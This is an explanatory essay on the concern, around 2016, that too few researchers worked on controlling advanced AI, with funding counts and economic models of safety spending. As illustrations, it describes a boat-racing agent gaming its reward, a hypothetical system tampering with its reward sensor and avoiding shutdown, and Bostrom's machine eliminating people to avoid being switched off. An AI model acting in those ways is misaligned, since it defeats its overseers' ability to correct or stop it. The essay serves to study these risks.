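# The concern, around 2016, that too few researchers worked on controlling advanced AI

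## What the control problem was and who studied it by 2016

General AI is an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do. The control problem is how to ensure that an AI more capable than people does what its makers intend, and that they can still change its goals or switch it off. In 2016 no general AI existed, and AI researchers disagreed about how far off it was. Some researchers, philosophers and funders still argued that far more people and money should go into the control problem, which had a tiny research community compared with the one making AI more capable. Other researchers thought the worry was premature or confused.

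Close variants of the term appeared in surveys and in funders' writing. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), used the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasts for the two are not quite interchangeable, because Karnofsky's term describes an effect on the world and Müller and Bostrom's describes an ability.

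### The argument about control

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the control problem at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His usual example is a paperclip factory run by a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than people, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He explained in an interview with the journalist James Pallister on the Oxford Martin School's website that such a machine may predict that people will want to switch it off once they have enough paperclips. A shutdown would mean fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to get rid of people. It also has a reason to take whatever they are using, including their food, homes and bodies, as raw material.

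The problem can arise without malice or misunderstanding on the AI's part. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2015 review by Open Philanthropy, says that a very intelligent agent might know exactly what people would have wanted and still pursue the flawed goal they actually gave it. Bostrom thought people might get only one attempt, since they could not control a superintelligence once it existed.

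The same review lists several conditions the argument depends on. The system must be broad in scope, able to reason about strategy and people as well as subjects like chemistry. It must also work as an agent, choosing actions by scoring their likely consequences, and people might build very capable tools that don't work this way long before they build such agents. Even an agent with a bad goal might do something useless rather than harmful, such as setting its own score to the maximum and stopping. Open Philanthropy's staff called the argument "highly speculative" but found the risk plausible and thought the stakes were large enough to justify preparing for it.

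### A badly specified goal in a real system

The paperclip machine is imaginary, but OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a small real case. They were training an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get as much numerical reward as it can. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race.

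The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It didn't need to finish the race to beat human players by an average of 20 percent on score, the only measure its designers had given it.

The boat was harmless, and its designers could see what had gone wrong by watching it and could change the reward. The control problem concerns systems whose designers could do neither. Karnofsky's post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, of May 2016, described how such a system might arise. If a learning system whose actions were not confined to a video game became good enough at learning, it could discover that the surest way to a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and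 to avoid shutdown for as long as possible so that nobody undoes the change. Formally, this would be a correct solution to the problem the designers set. Karnofsky added that the behaviour might not appear until a system was quite sophisticated, in which case years of tests on weaker systems would give no warning of it. The boat is good evidence that people write down goals that differ from what they mean, but the rest of the argument was conjecture in 2016.

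### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems do more things or do them better, while AI safety research aims mainly to reduce their risks. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to give systems the goals their makers intend, which the boat did not have.

What safety research might consist of, as ordinary experimental work, became much clearer when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five problems and illustrated them with an office cleaning robot:

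- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and nobody thought to tell it that vases matter.
- Rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and it cannot ask the owner about every object.
- While experimenting with ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It carries habits that were fine in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

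In the vase and vision examples, the designer has written the wrong goal. In the phones example, the goal is right but impractical to check often. The mop and factory floor examples are failures of learning, which can happen even when the goal is right. Amodei and his co-authors called all of these "accidents" and distinguished them from problems of privacy, fairness and military use, which they also thought worth studying.

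Jan Leike, who joined the safety group at the London AI company DeepMind in 2016, described the problems he worked on as "orthogonal to capability", a phrase Business Insider quoted from his website. He meant questions such as how to design or learn a good objective, which a researcher can ask however capable the system is. In practice, safety and capability work can overlap. OpenAI's proposed remedies for the boat included letting the agent imitate human players and having people judge its attempts. A researcher who gets the boat to finish the race that way makes it a little safer and much more useful, so it is not obvious whether the work counts as safety or capability research. People who count safety researchers have to decide how to classify such work, and they have used different rules.

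### The organisations

The oldest group working on the problem was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its original mission was to build a friendly, self-improving AI. It later worked to reduce the risk that others would build an unfriendly one, and from 2013 it concentrated on mathematical research. Its work drew more on formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning research did.

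Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study the long-term future in general. In *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian found FHI's staff discussing famine and space empires as well as AI, so not everyone there can be counted as working on the control problem. Still, Oxford University announced in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that a new grant would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. Cambridge had a similar body, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, from 2013.

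The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began in Boston in 2014 under the physicist Max Tegmark. It was largely run by volunteers, and it mattered in this period because it brought people together and gave out grants.

No university centre on the control problem was led by mainstream AI researchers until August 2016, when Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). One of the centre's planned topics was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's values from their behaviour, so that nobody has to write the goal down. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the launch, knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic as focused on these risks as Russell, which suggests how few senior academics worked on the problem.

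The companies mainly did capabilities research but had small teams working on safety. DeepMind hired Leike, Pedro Ortega and Viktoriya Krakovna, who had co-founded FLI, for its safety group. *Concrete Problems* had co-authors from OpenAI, a non-profit AI company started in December 2015, and Google Brain, Google's deep learning group.

Until about 2016 the institutes and the mainstream field had little to do with each other. Karnofsky noted that few people at the institutes had much experience in mainstream AI and machine learning research. Amodei and colleagues observed that MIRI had worked at a more philosophical level and had paid little attention to modern machine learning.

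### From 2014 to 2016

The field's leading professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had looked at long-term risks once before, through a panel in 2008 and 2009. Most attendees at its meeting doubted that an AI would rapidly improve itself beyond human control. Bart Selman, who co-organised the long-term group, told Khatchadourian that participants took an academic interest in something they believed would not happen.

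*Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and became a bestseller. AI was also moving faster than some of its own practitioners expected. That October Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. Google announced a system that captioned photographs a month later. (Poggio was unimpressed, and said the system did not understand what it saw.)

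In early January 2015, FLI brought AI researchers and people worried about AI risk together in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER in Cambridge, reported more than 70 initial signatories, including all three founders of DeepMind. Thousands more signed later. The letter, which FLI hosts as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research "not only on making AI more capable" but also on making it robust and beneficial. Within days, Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants, CSER (2015) reported, and nearly 300 applicants sought funding in the first round.

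In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo itself posed no control problem, but the match was a very public sign of progress on a problem programmers had long struggled with, and it came while funders were deciding how seriously to take the subject. On 6 May Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority for the year. He meant mainly a priority for senior staff time, which was scarcer for the organisation than money, and he conceded that much of the reasoning was "highly debatable".

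*Concrete Problems* appeared in June. Chris Olah (2016), introducing it on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that most earlier discussion had been very hypothetical and speculative. He and his co-authors thought researchers could study accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence. The paper probably did more than the book to make safety a respectable topic for machine learning researchers. It also widened the subject to include problems such as a robot breaking vases, and work on those may or may not help with an AI that resists shutdown.

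### Why so few, and who disagreed

Bostrom guessed in the Pallister interview that about six people in the world were working on the control problem. He attributed the low number to a "crackpot factor", saying that academics had long been wary of a field with so many cranks in it. He told Khatchadourian much the same, adding that science fiction and popular media had set the level of rigour.

This explanation is probably partly right, but it is one of several, and it comes from someone with a stake in the answer. If concern for their reputations kept people away, we can't infer from their absence whether the problem is real. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said he had explored such questions decades earlier, written a short paper, and concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. By that account, his reason was a judgement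 about the research rather than fear of ridicule. Karnofsky blamed incentives, since the culture and institutions of AI research gave people little reason to engage. Amodei and colleagues suggested that there had been little to study until recently, because simple agents in simple environments hardly ever game their rewards in a dangerous way.

Many prominent researchers rejected the concern outright. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away", and another leading researcher compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Russell, who shared the concern, liked to tell how Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. The physicist Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

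Etzioni observed that much of this disagreement was about dates, but not all of it was. Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, did not expect general AI before 2070, but he doubted that people could control it, because less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. The open letter does not prove that the field shared Bostrom's fears. Etzioni could sign it without contradicting his own views, since its text covers law, economics and computer security and does not mention extinction. Open Philanthropy admitted that it could not tell how many signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control.

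### Terms used in counting

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two people working half time make one FTE. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives relative to its importance. Open Philanthropy used it, along with importance and tractability, to choose causes, reasoning that one more person or dollar usually achieves more on a problem that has received little effort so far. Safety share is safety work as a percentage of all AI work, which can be measured in people, money, computing power or papers.

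Estimates of how many researchers work on safety can differ greatly depending on whether they count people or full-time equivalents (FTEs). Suppose a laboratory has 200 full-time researchers, of whom 4 work only on safety and another 12 spend a quarter of their time on it. Counting everyone involved gives 16 people, or 8 percent of the researchers. Counting FTEs gives 7, or 3.5 percent. The number of safety researchers can also rise while their share falls. If the safety staff doubles while the laboratory triples, the safety share falls by a third.

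## Why a small number of researchers was seen as a danger

Few people work on most research topics, and nobody takes fright. The people who worried in 2016 about the size of the safety field thought this topic was different, and their argument went roughly like this:

1. General AI may arrive within a few decades.
2. Its goals may be wrong unless somebody solves a hard technical problem.
3. The solution has to come before such a system exists, and the work takes years.
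4. Companies and universities have little incentive to do that work.
5. One more researcher on the problem therefore matters a great deal.

Karnofsky's May 2016 post on AI risk as a philanthropic opportunity is the closest to a full statement of the argument. He organized it around Open Philanthropy's tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether more work would make progress). He reasoned in expected value, multiplying how bad an outcome would be by its probability, and didn't claim that every step was probable. On this approach, a small chance of an enormous disaster can matter more than a near-certain but modest harm. The argument can therefore hold despite considerable doubt about when advanced AI would arrive and what goals it would have. But it fails if work done in 2016 could make no difference, and Karnofsky had the most trouble with objections on that point.

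### A one-in-ten chance within twenty years

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more. To make the term easier to check, he said AI would qualify if, for example, it could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 at a similar cost. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at 10 percent or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1 percent or more. He also thought it quite plausible that the technology was over a century away.

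Surveys played a smaller part in this than readers might expect. The best one that Karnofsky could find was Müller and Bostrom's. They asked a group of leading researchers for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 10 percent chance of existing, and the median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034. Karnofsky suspected that people had answered off the top of their heads. Those who bothered to reply might be enthusiasts, which would make the dates too early. They might also have ignored how fast the field was growing, which would make the dates too late. (Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind, and OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion.)

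Karnofsky relied more on long conversations with three young researchers, Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which technical obstacles remained. They were his close friends, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. Amodei and Olah were also about to publish *Concrete Problems*, so the same few people supplied much of the forecast and much of the evidence that there was useful work to do. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

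His staff did approach 35 AI researchers whom they didn't already know well, and spoke to 25, about three quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few prominent researchers whom they suspected of scepticism declined to talk. Most of those who talked had not spent much time on the subject. This is weak evidence for the forecast, but it does suggest that the field's senior people were not already working on the problem quietly.

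### Goals and deadlines

The worry about wrong goals came partly from uneven progress in machine learning. In their 2015 review, Open Philanthropy's staff had the impression that existing methods had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals. In an interview with Fitch in *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom gave a reason to expect this difficulty to last. He thought nobody could write down everything people care about, with all the trade-offs, and get it right on the first attempt. He preferred to have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had far longer to think. This would make the list unnecessary, but somebody would still have to specify the process correctly.

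A small mistake could have large effects, as with the paperclip machine, because some actions are useful for almost any purpose. Andrew Critch's slide talk *Superintelligence alignment as the world's top research priority*, from his time at MIRI and CHAI, lists examples such as acquiring matter and energy, self-defence and becoming more intelligent. Testing might not catch the mistake. Because a bridge does one job in a limited range of conditions, engineers can show that it is safe, but Open Philanthropy's staff saw no clear way to do the same for an agent that acts in a very wide range of conditions. Karnofsky added that bad behaviour may be hard to tell from clever behaviour.

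None of this makes a disaster likely. Karnofsky's rough impression was that the overall probability of a catastrophic accident was not high, partly because he expected people to take precautions. He had found "very large differences of opinion" about that probability.

Most technologies become safer after their accidents. The argument is that AI may be an exception, because a system beyond human control may prevent people from correcting it. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Independent on 1 May 2014, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it and its long-term impact on whether anyone can. They asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent word that it would arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply "OK, call us when you get here",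 they wrote, but the world was treating AI more or less that way.

In Critch's version, aliens thirty light years away announce a travel experiment that has a 50 percent chance of bringing them to Earth within thirty years. He asked whether 1 percent, 10 percent or 90 percent of the world's greatest minds should prepare. He pointed out that AI researchers gave roughly the same odds of high-level machine intelligence over the same period.

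The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks an uncertain date is a reason to do nothing, but it has weaknesses as an argument about AI. The aliens arrive fully formed, with their own intentions, whereas people build AI in stages and can study each stage. The comparison also rests on the assumption that preparation would help, and it isn't obvious what a tenth of the world's greatest minds would do about the aliens.

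### Why the work would not happen by itself

Critch thought competition kept the people building AI from working on alignment without encouragement, however important the problem was. Leading teams attracted the best researchers by beating one another on tests of machine intelligence, so every hour a researcher spent on alignment reduced the team's lead. Even a team that cared about the long term would want to be ahead, because it trusted itself with general AI more than it trusted its rivals.

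The Stanford economist Charles Jones later described the same trap as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He told Gilson (2026) that each laboratory reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing, and that it may be safer than the others, so it should stay in the race. In addition, a company that builds a dangerous system collects the profits if things go well, while everybody shares the loss if they don't.

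Hawking and his co-authors wrote that little serious research was going on outside four non-profit institutes: CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. They knew the subject well but were hardly neutral, since Tegmark led FLI and Russell was on CSER's advisory board. FLI's first call for proposals is better evidence. The roughly 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million in total, about ten times what Musk had given. Plenty of academics were evidently willing to work in the area if somebody paid for it, but the call also covered law, economics and autonomous weapons, so many applicants were not offering to work on control.

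Karnofsky also had doubts about how neglected the problem was. Several well-funded laboratories and many researchers had said they wanted to reduce the risks, and he thought they might eventually cover every useful approach, making his own grants unnecessary.

The conclusion about one more researcher depends on diminishing returns. If six people work on a problem, a seventh increases the effort by a sixth and probably takes on something more important than a thousand-and-first would. Returns usually diminish this way, but they may not in a very young field, where a seventh researcher may have nobody to learn from, no agreed questions and nowhere to publish. Karnofsky found relatively few grants ready to make. He hoped to spend much of the money on building the field, so that more people with strong technical backgrounds would think about the risks and stay in it, even if their first projects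 came to nothing.

### Critch's calculation

Critch also tried to express the neglect as a single number. His blog post on alignment spending, *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP*, carries no date, but it welcomes a new AI initiative at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which places it in early 2017. He put world spending on alignment for human-level AI at about $9 million a year and world GDP at about $75 trillion:

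$9 million ÷ $75 trillion = 0.00000012, or 0.000012 percent

Critch rounded this to 0.00001 percent. About $5 million funded 24 technical research projects, and $4 million funded another 20 on related efforts such as recruitment. The median technical project had $100,000 a year, which would hardly pay for more than one researcher. The figures came from a database that Sebastian Farquhar of the Global Priorities Project had compiled. It used a much looser definition of alignment research than Critch's, so by Critch's standard the true figure was lower.

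Critch then asked whether an outside observer, watching humans prepare to replace themselves as the most intelligent agents on the planet, would find it unreasonable for them to spend 1 percent, or 0.1 percent, of their effort on thinking about the change. In money, those shares would be $750 billion and $75 billion a year. Actual spending was about one eight-thousandth of the smaller figure.

This percentage is weak evidence, because almost any single research topic looks tiny next to the output of the whole world, and any field with a budget of $9 million would have had the same percentage. Critch may also have compared two different categories of work. The $9 million was for alignment and related efforts, whereas "explicitly reasoning about that transition" could also include broader work on AI and society, such as the MIT and Harvard initiative, which he said was not alignment research.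 His figures of 1 percent and 0.1 percent were appeals to intuition, not calculations. His recommendation was much more modest. He wanted spending above 0.00001 percent, expected it to at least double within a year or two, and said he was not proposing to spend money on the problem without direction.

### The objection that it was too early

Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He made the comparison in an interview, *The case against killer robots* (2015), which Robohub carried that February. He repeated it at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016).

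Ng objected that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and said of something so distant, "I don't know how to productively work on that". In the same interview, of which Jezebel has a copy, he gave some reasons for thinking it might be that far off. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng inferred that humans learn in a very different way. Programs no longer translate far worse than people, though they are still trained on far more text than a person reads.

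Karnofsky allowed that Ng might be right about certain kinds of advanced AI, but he had looked for a systematic argument that they were centuries away and had not found one. The researchers Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave, on average, a 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence well within 200 years. Ng's dates now look too late. By November 2026, the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, was using a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the top human experts in 18 months.

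But even if Ng was wrong about the date, he could have been right that there was nothing useful to do in 2016. Karnofsky himself used to give a lot of weight to the idea that early technical work would almost certainly be irrelevant, because the important methods would be so different by the time transformative AI arrived. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was his forecast. If transformative AI came within twenty years, the methods would have had less time to change. Early work has its best chance of mattering in that scenario, so a funder who cares most about it can act as if it were true. This is a sensible bet, but the original objection still applies if AI takes a century.

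The other reason was that researchers had shown him problems that seemed worth solving no matter when advanced AI arrived. Many were similar to those that *Concrete Problems* described the following month. Solutions might apply directly to later systems or lead to techniques that did. Even if they didn't, the problems would give newcomers something concrete to work on, and he thought it would be difficult to build a research community without that.

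Critch's slides contain another partial answer, which is to spread the work over several possible futures. He judged that *Concrete Problems* would matter in about five years, a MIRI agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems in ten, and mathematical work on decision theory and probability in fifteen. The mathematical work assumes the least about how people will build AI, so it is the least likely to go out of date, but it is also the hardest to test against a real system.

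### The objection that others would do it later

In 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff raised a different objection to their own view. They thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. Once those risks became imminent and easier to understand, other people might do the most important work with better knowledge and tools, making early efforts redundant or inefficient. Karnofsky similarly expected that if transformative AI were very close, many people would be intensely aware of the danger and would work to reduce it.

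The staff had several replies. The risk might come sooner than expected, since many respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years. A mature research effort might be needed years before the technology arrived, and such efforts grow slowly. People who shape a field early can influence what it does decades later. Some of the research would also help with nearer problems, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, even if it did nothing for the distant ones.

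The reply about slow growth seems the strongest of these, because money can arrive in a month but researchers take longer to gain experience. Critch observed that several years had passed between the big successes of deep learning and the first serious funding for research on its social effects, and he wanted such funding to come before the advances instead. His point about competition is also relevant. If rivalry makes teams neglect safety when general AI is decades away, it may well do so when general AI is close. In that case, visible danger alone would not bring in the missing work.

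Economists have since modelled when to spend on safety and reached different conclusions. Gan describes two growth models, from 2016 and 2020, that favour waiting: a society shifts resources towards safety as it gets richer, provided that extra consumption quickly loses its value. In Gan's own model, safety spending should come early relative to what customers receive, because knowledge bought early reduces all the danger that remains. The results differ because Gan assumes that the danger ends with the 18-month transition, which leaves little for late knowledge to protect, while the older models have no such cut-off.

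### Attention and people

Bostrom came to see a shortage of researchers as a bigger problem than a lack of attention. In an undated interview, apparently from about 2016 or 2017, he told Fitch that one purpose of *Superintelligence* had been to get people to take the risk seriously, and that he regarded this as achieved. He said the field now needed "some really bright researchers" and a good direction for them to work in.

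In 2014, the field could have been small because few people had noticed the problem. If many people had noticed it by 2017 and the field was still small, the cause had to be a shortage of suitable people, of jobs for them, or of questions they could usefully work on. More publicity would not fix any of these shortages.

Publicizing the danger could even do harm. Bostrom worried that AI developers who felt others were portraying them as villains would band together and deny any risk. Karnofsky thought publicity had already contributed to crude press coverage, which could lead to premature regulation and turn researchers against the subject. Both wanted more safety researchers, preferably from within mainstream AI, and neither thought frightening people was a good way to get them.

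### How much would be enough

Even if everything above is true, the field could still have been the right size. Thousands of people worked on capabilities and a few dozen on safety, but that ratio alone doesn't show that safety had too few. Some problems need one clever theorem, and six people may be plenty. For others, ten thousand would be too few, or no number would help because nobody knows where to start. Deciding whether there were too few researchers requires some idea of how large the risk is, how much of it an extra researcher would remove, and what that person would otherwise be doing.

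Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tried to set such a standard for spending. He started from the value of around $10 million that US government agencies place on a statistical life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. US GDP per head is about $86,000, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's output. Spread over twenty years, this comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. The estimate counts only people already alive.

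For comparison, Jones noted that the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting activity to fight Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He conceded that nobody knows whether that was the right amount.

The $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk, and real spending might remove very little of it. Jones's model therefore has a country choose what share of its income to spend before a single moment of danger. At the best level of spending,

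s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent and δ is the risk of extinction. The value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, is v, and $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000 makes it about 180. The remaining term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones took 0.01 as a low value for η and 1 percent for the risk, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8 percent of GDP.

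Nobody has measured η, so he worked through a range of scenarios. In the baseline there is a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones put this more simply in slides from August 2025: a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. His results include these:

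| Scenario | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57 |
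| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5 | 0.56 |

As spending becomes more effective, the best level of spending rises and then falls. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk, the best level is 7.2 percent of GDP. The best level rises to 15.8 percent if that spending would remove half the removable risk, but falls to 12.5 percent if it would remove 80 percent, because less risk is then left for further spending to remove.

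In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero if spending reduces the risk too little. This happens if the initial risk is 0.1 percent, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. The best amount drops abruptly, from 5.9 percent of GDP when spending can remove 20 percent of the risk to zero when it can remove 10 percent.

To deal with the uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with random values for the initial risk, between 0 and 2 percent, and for the share of it that spending could remove, between none and all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. The same paper therefore gives three figures: at least 1 percent in most runs, about 8 percent on average across the runs, and about 16 percent in a single scenario.

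These percentages conflict with Jones's own valuation of $10 million a life. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs each person about $86,000 and lowers their risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000. The spending is not worthwhile on those terms, yet the model's recommended spending is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but weighs only one year's cost against the value of the lives saved. Counting all ten years of cost would lower the figures in the table and take the baseline to zero.

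The valuation he started from does not have this problem and gives a simpler test. At $10 million a life, spending is worthwhile if each dollar per person cuts everyone's risk of death by more than one in ten million. One percent of US GDP for one year is about $860 per person, so it would have to cut the risk by about 0.009 percentage points. If the risk is 1 percent, that is a little under a hundredth of it. Jones ended his August slides with a lower figure, a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion, which he thought was straightforward to justify. One year of spending at that level would have to cut a 1 percent risk by about a three-hundredth.

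Critch's $9 million was less than three cents for each American. Counting only American lives, it was worth spending if it reduced the risk by about three in a billion. That is a very small reduction, which explains why people who took the risk at all seriously found the budget absurdly small. It doesn't prove that the next $9 million, or the next $9 billion, would also have been worth spending. Someone who agreed with Ng that there was no productive work to do would have said that even the first $9 million was not worth spending.

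Readers also objected most strongly over what the money would achieve. Commenting on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's figures whose title means a shortfall of more than a thousandfold, one reader asked how much risk a dollar was supposed to remove. The same reader feared that $100 billion a year from a government could be worse than spending nothing, since people in the field already accused one another of increasing the danger. Jones's equations exclude that possibility because they have more spending always lowering the risk. Another commenter noted that some charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than $10 million. That is a good reason for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible to choose those charities, but Jones was asking what Americans should pay to protect themselves.

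*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the more basic complaint that work of this kind assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and does not examine what incentives it would have to harm or help them. Anyone who shares this doubt can enter a smaller risk in Jones's model, but the model doesn't help them choose the number.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) also reached a large figure, using a different method. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they found that society should pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if it is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates. They compared a risky future with one in which the payment guarantees a good outcome, so they too measured the value of safety and left open whether spending could achieve it. They set their result beside an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI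 publications concern safety and called the underinvestment "colossal". Because a share of publications and a share of consumption are different quantities, the comparison is weaker evidence of underinvestment than "colossal" suggests.

Some proposals set a target for safety work as a share of AI work. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan's own model divides a laboratory's computing power and starts with 50 percent for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. In the model, if customers gave up 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise get during the 18-month transition, and the laboratory used the freed computing power for safety early, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 percent in a pessimistic scenario and from 25 to 14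 percent in a milder one. Gan took the starting risks from people's judgements and presents the results as conditional on them.

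## Counts of people and money from 2014 to 2017

Most of the figures quoted in these years for the size of the safety field come from a few sources. Bostrom made a guess in an interview, 80,000 Hours (a non-profit that advises people on using their careers to do good) published estimates in 2016 and 2017, and Sebastian Farquhar listed the field's budgets in early 2017. Nobody ran a census, and the people who produced these figures knew the field well and wanted it to grow.

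### Six people, then fewer than a hundred

Bostrom's figure of about six people is the lowest. He gave it to Pallister in the 2014 interview on the Oxford Martin School website, after saying that the exact number was hard to estimate. He didn't list the six or say whether he was counting only full-time researchers. By the end of the article, Pallister was writing about "these half dozen researchers", which made the estimate sound a little firmer.

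Later budget figures suggest that the guess was reasonable. MIRI and FHI did almost all the work in 2014, and Farquhar put their technical spending at $0.95 million. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, or $250,000 per fellow including overhead. At that rate, the 2014 technical spending would have paid for about four researchers. Adding one or two of Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford brings the total to roughly six. The guess is too low if it was meant to include everyone who wrote about AI strategy or kept the institutes running.

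In April 2016, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* put total funding for research on the risks of superintelligent machines at "well under $10 million a year", with no breakdown. In a longer profile of the problem in 2017, Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on making AI safe. He and his colleagues had talked to Bostrom, Leike, the head of MIRI and several others in the field, so they were well placed to notice if the true number was 500. But the estimate gives only an upper limit, so it is as consistent with 40 people as with 95.

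The profile also put spending at $9 million for 2017. Split equally among 100 people, that is $90,000 each including all overheads, about a third of what a researcher cost at MIRI or at a company. At an average of $200,000, the money would have paid for 45 people. The two figures are easiest to reconcile if many of the 100 were students or worked part time, and some certainly did. The forecasting project AI Impacts received $8,700 from FHI and $49,310 from FLI in 2015. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this was enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. The field probably had well under 100 full-time equivalents.

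### The budgets of MIRI and FHI

Open Philanthropy's 2015 review tried to list who was working on the risks and what they had to spend. It has five organisations and only two amounts:

| Organisation | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,237,557 | Contributions raised in 2014 |
| FHI | About $1 million | Annual budget for 2013 |
| CSER | Not available | |
| FLI | Not available | |
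| Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI | Not available | |

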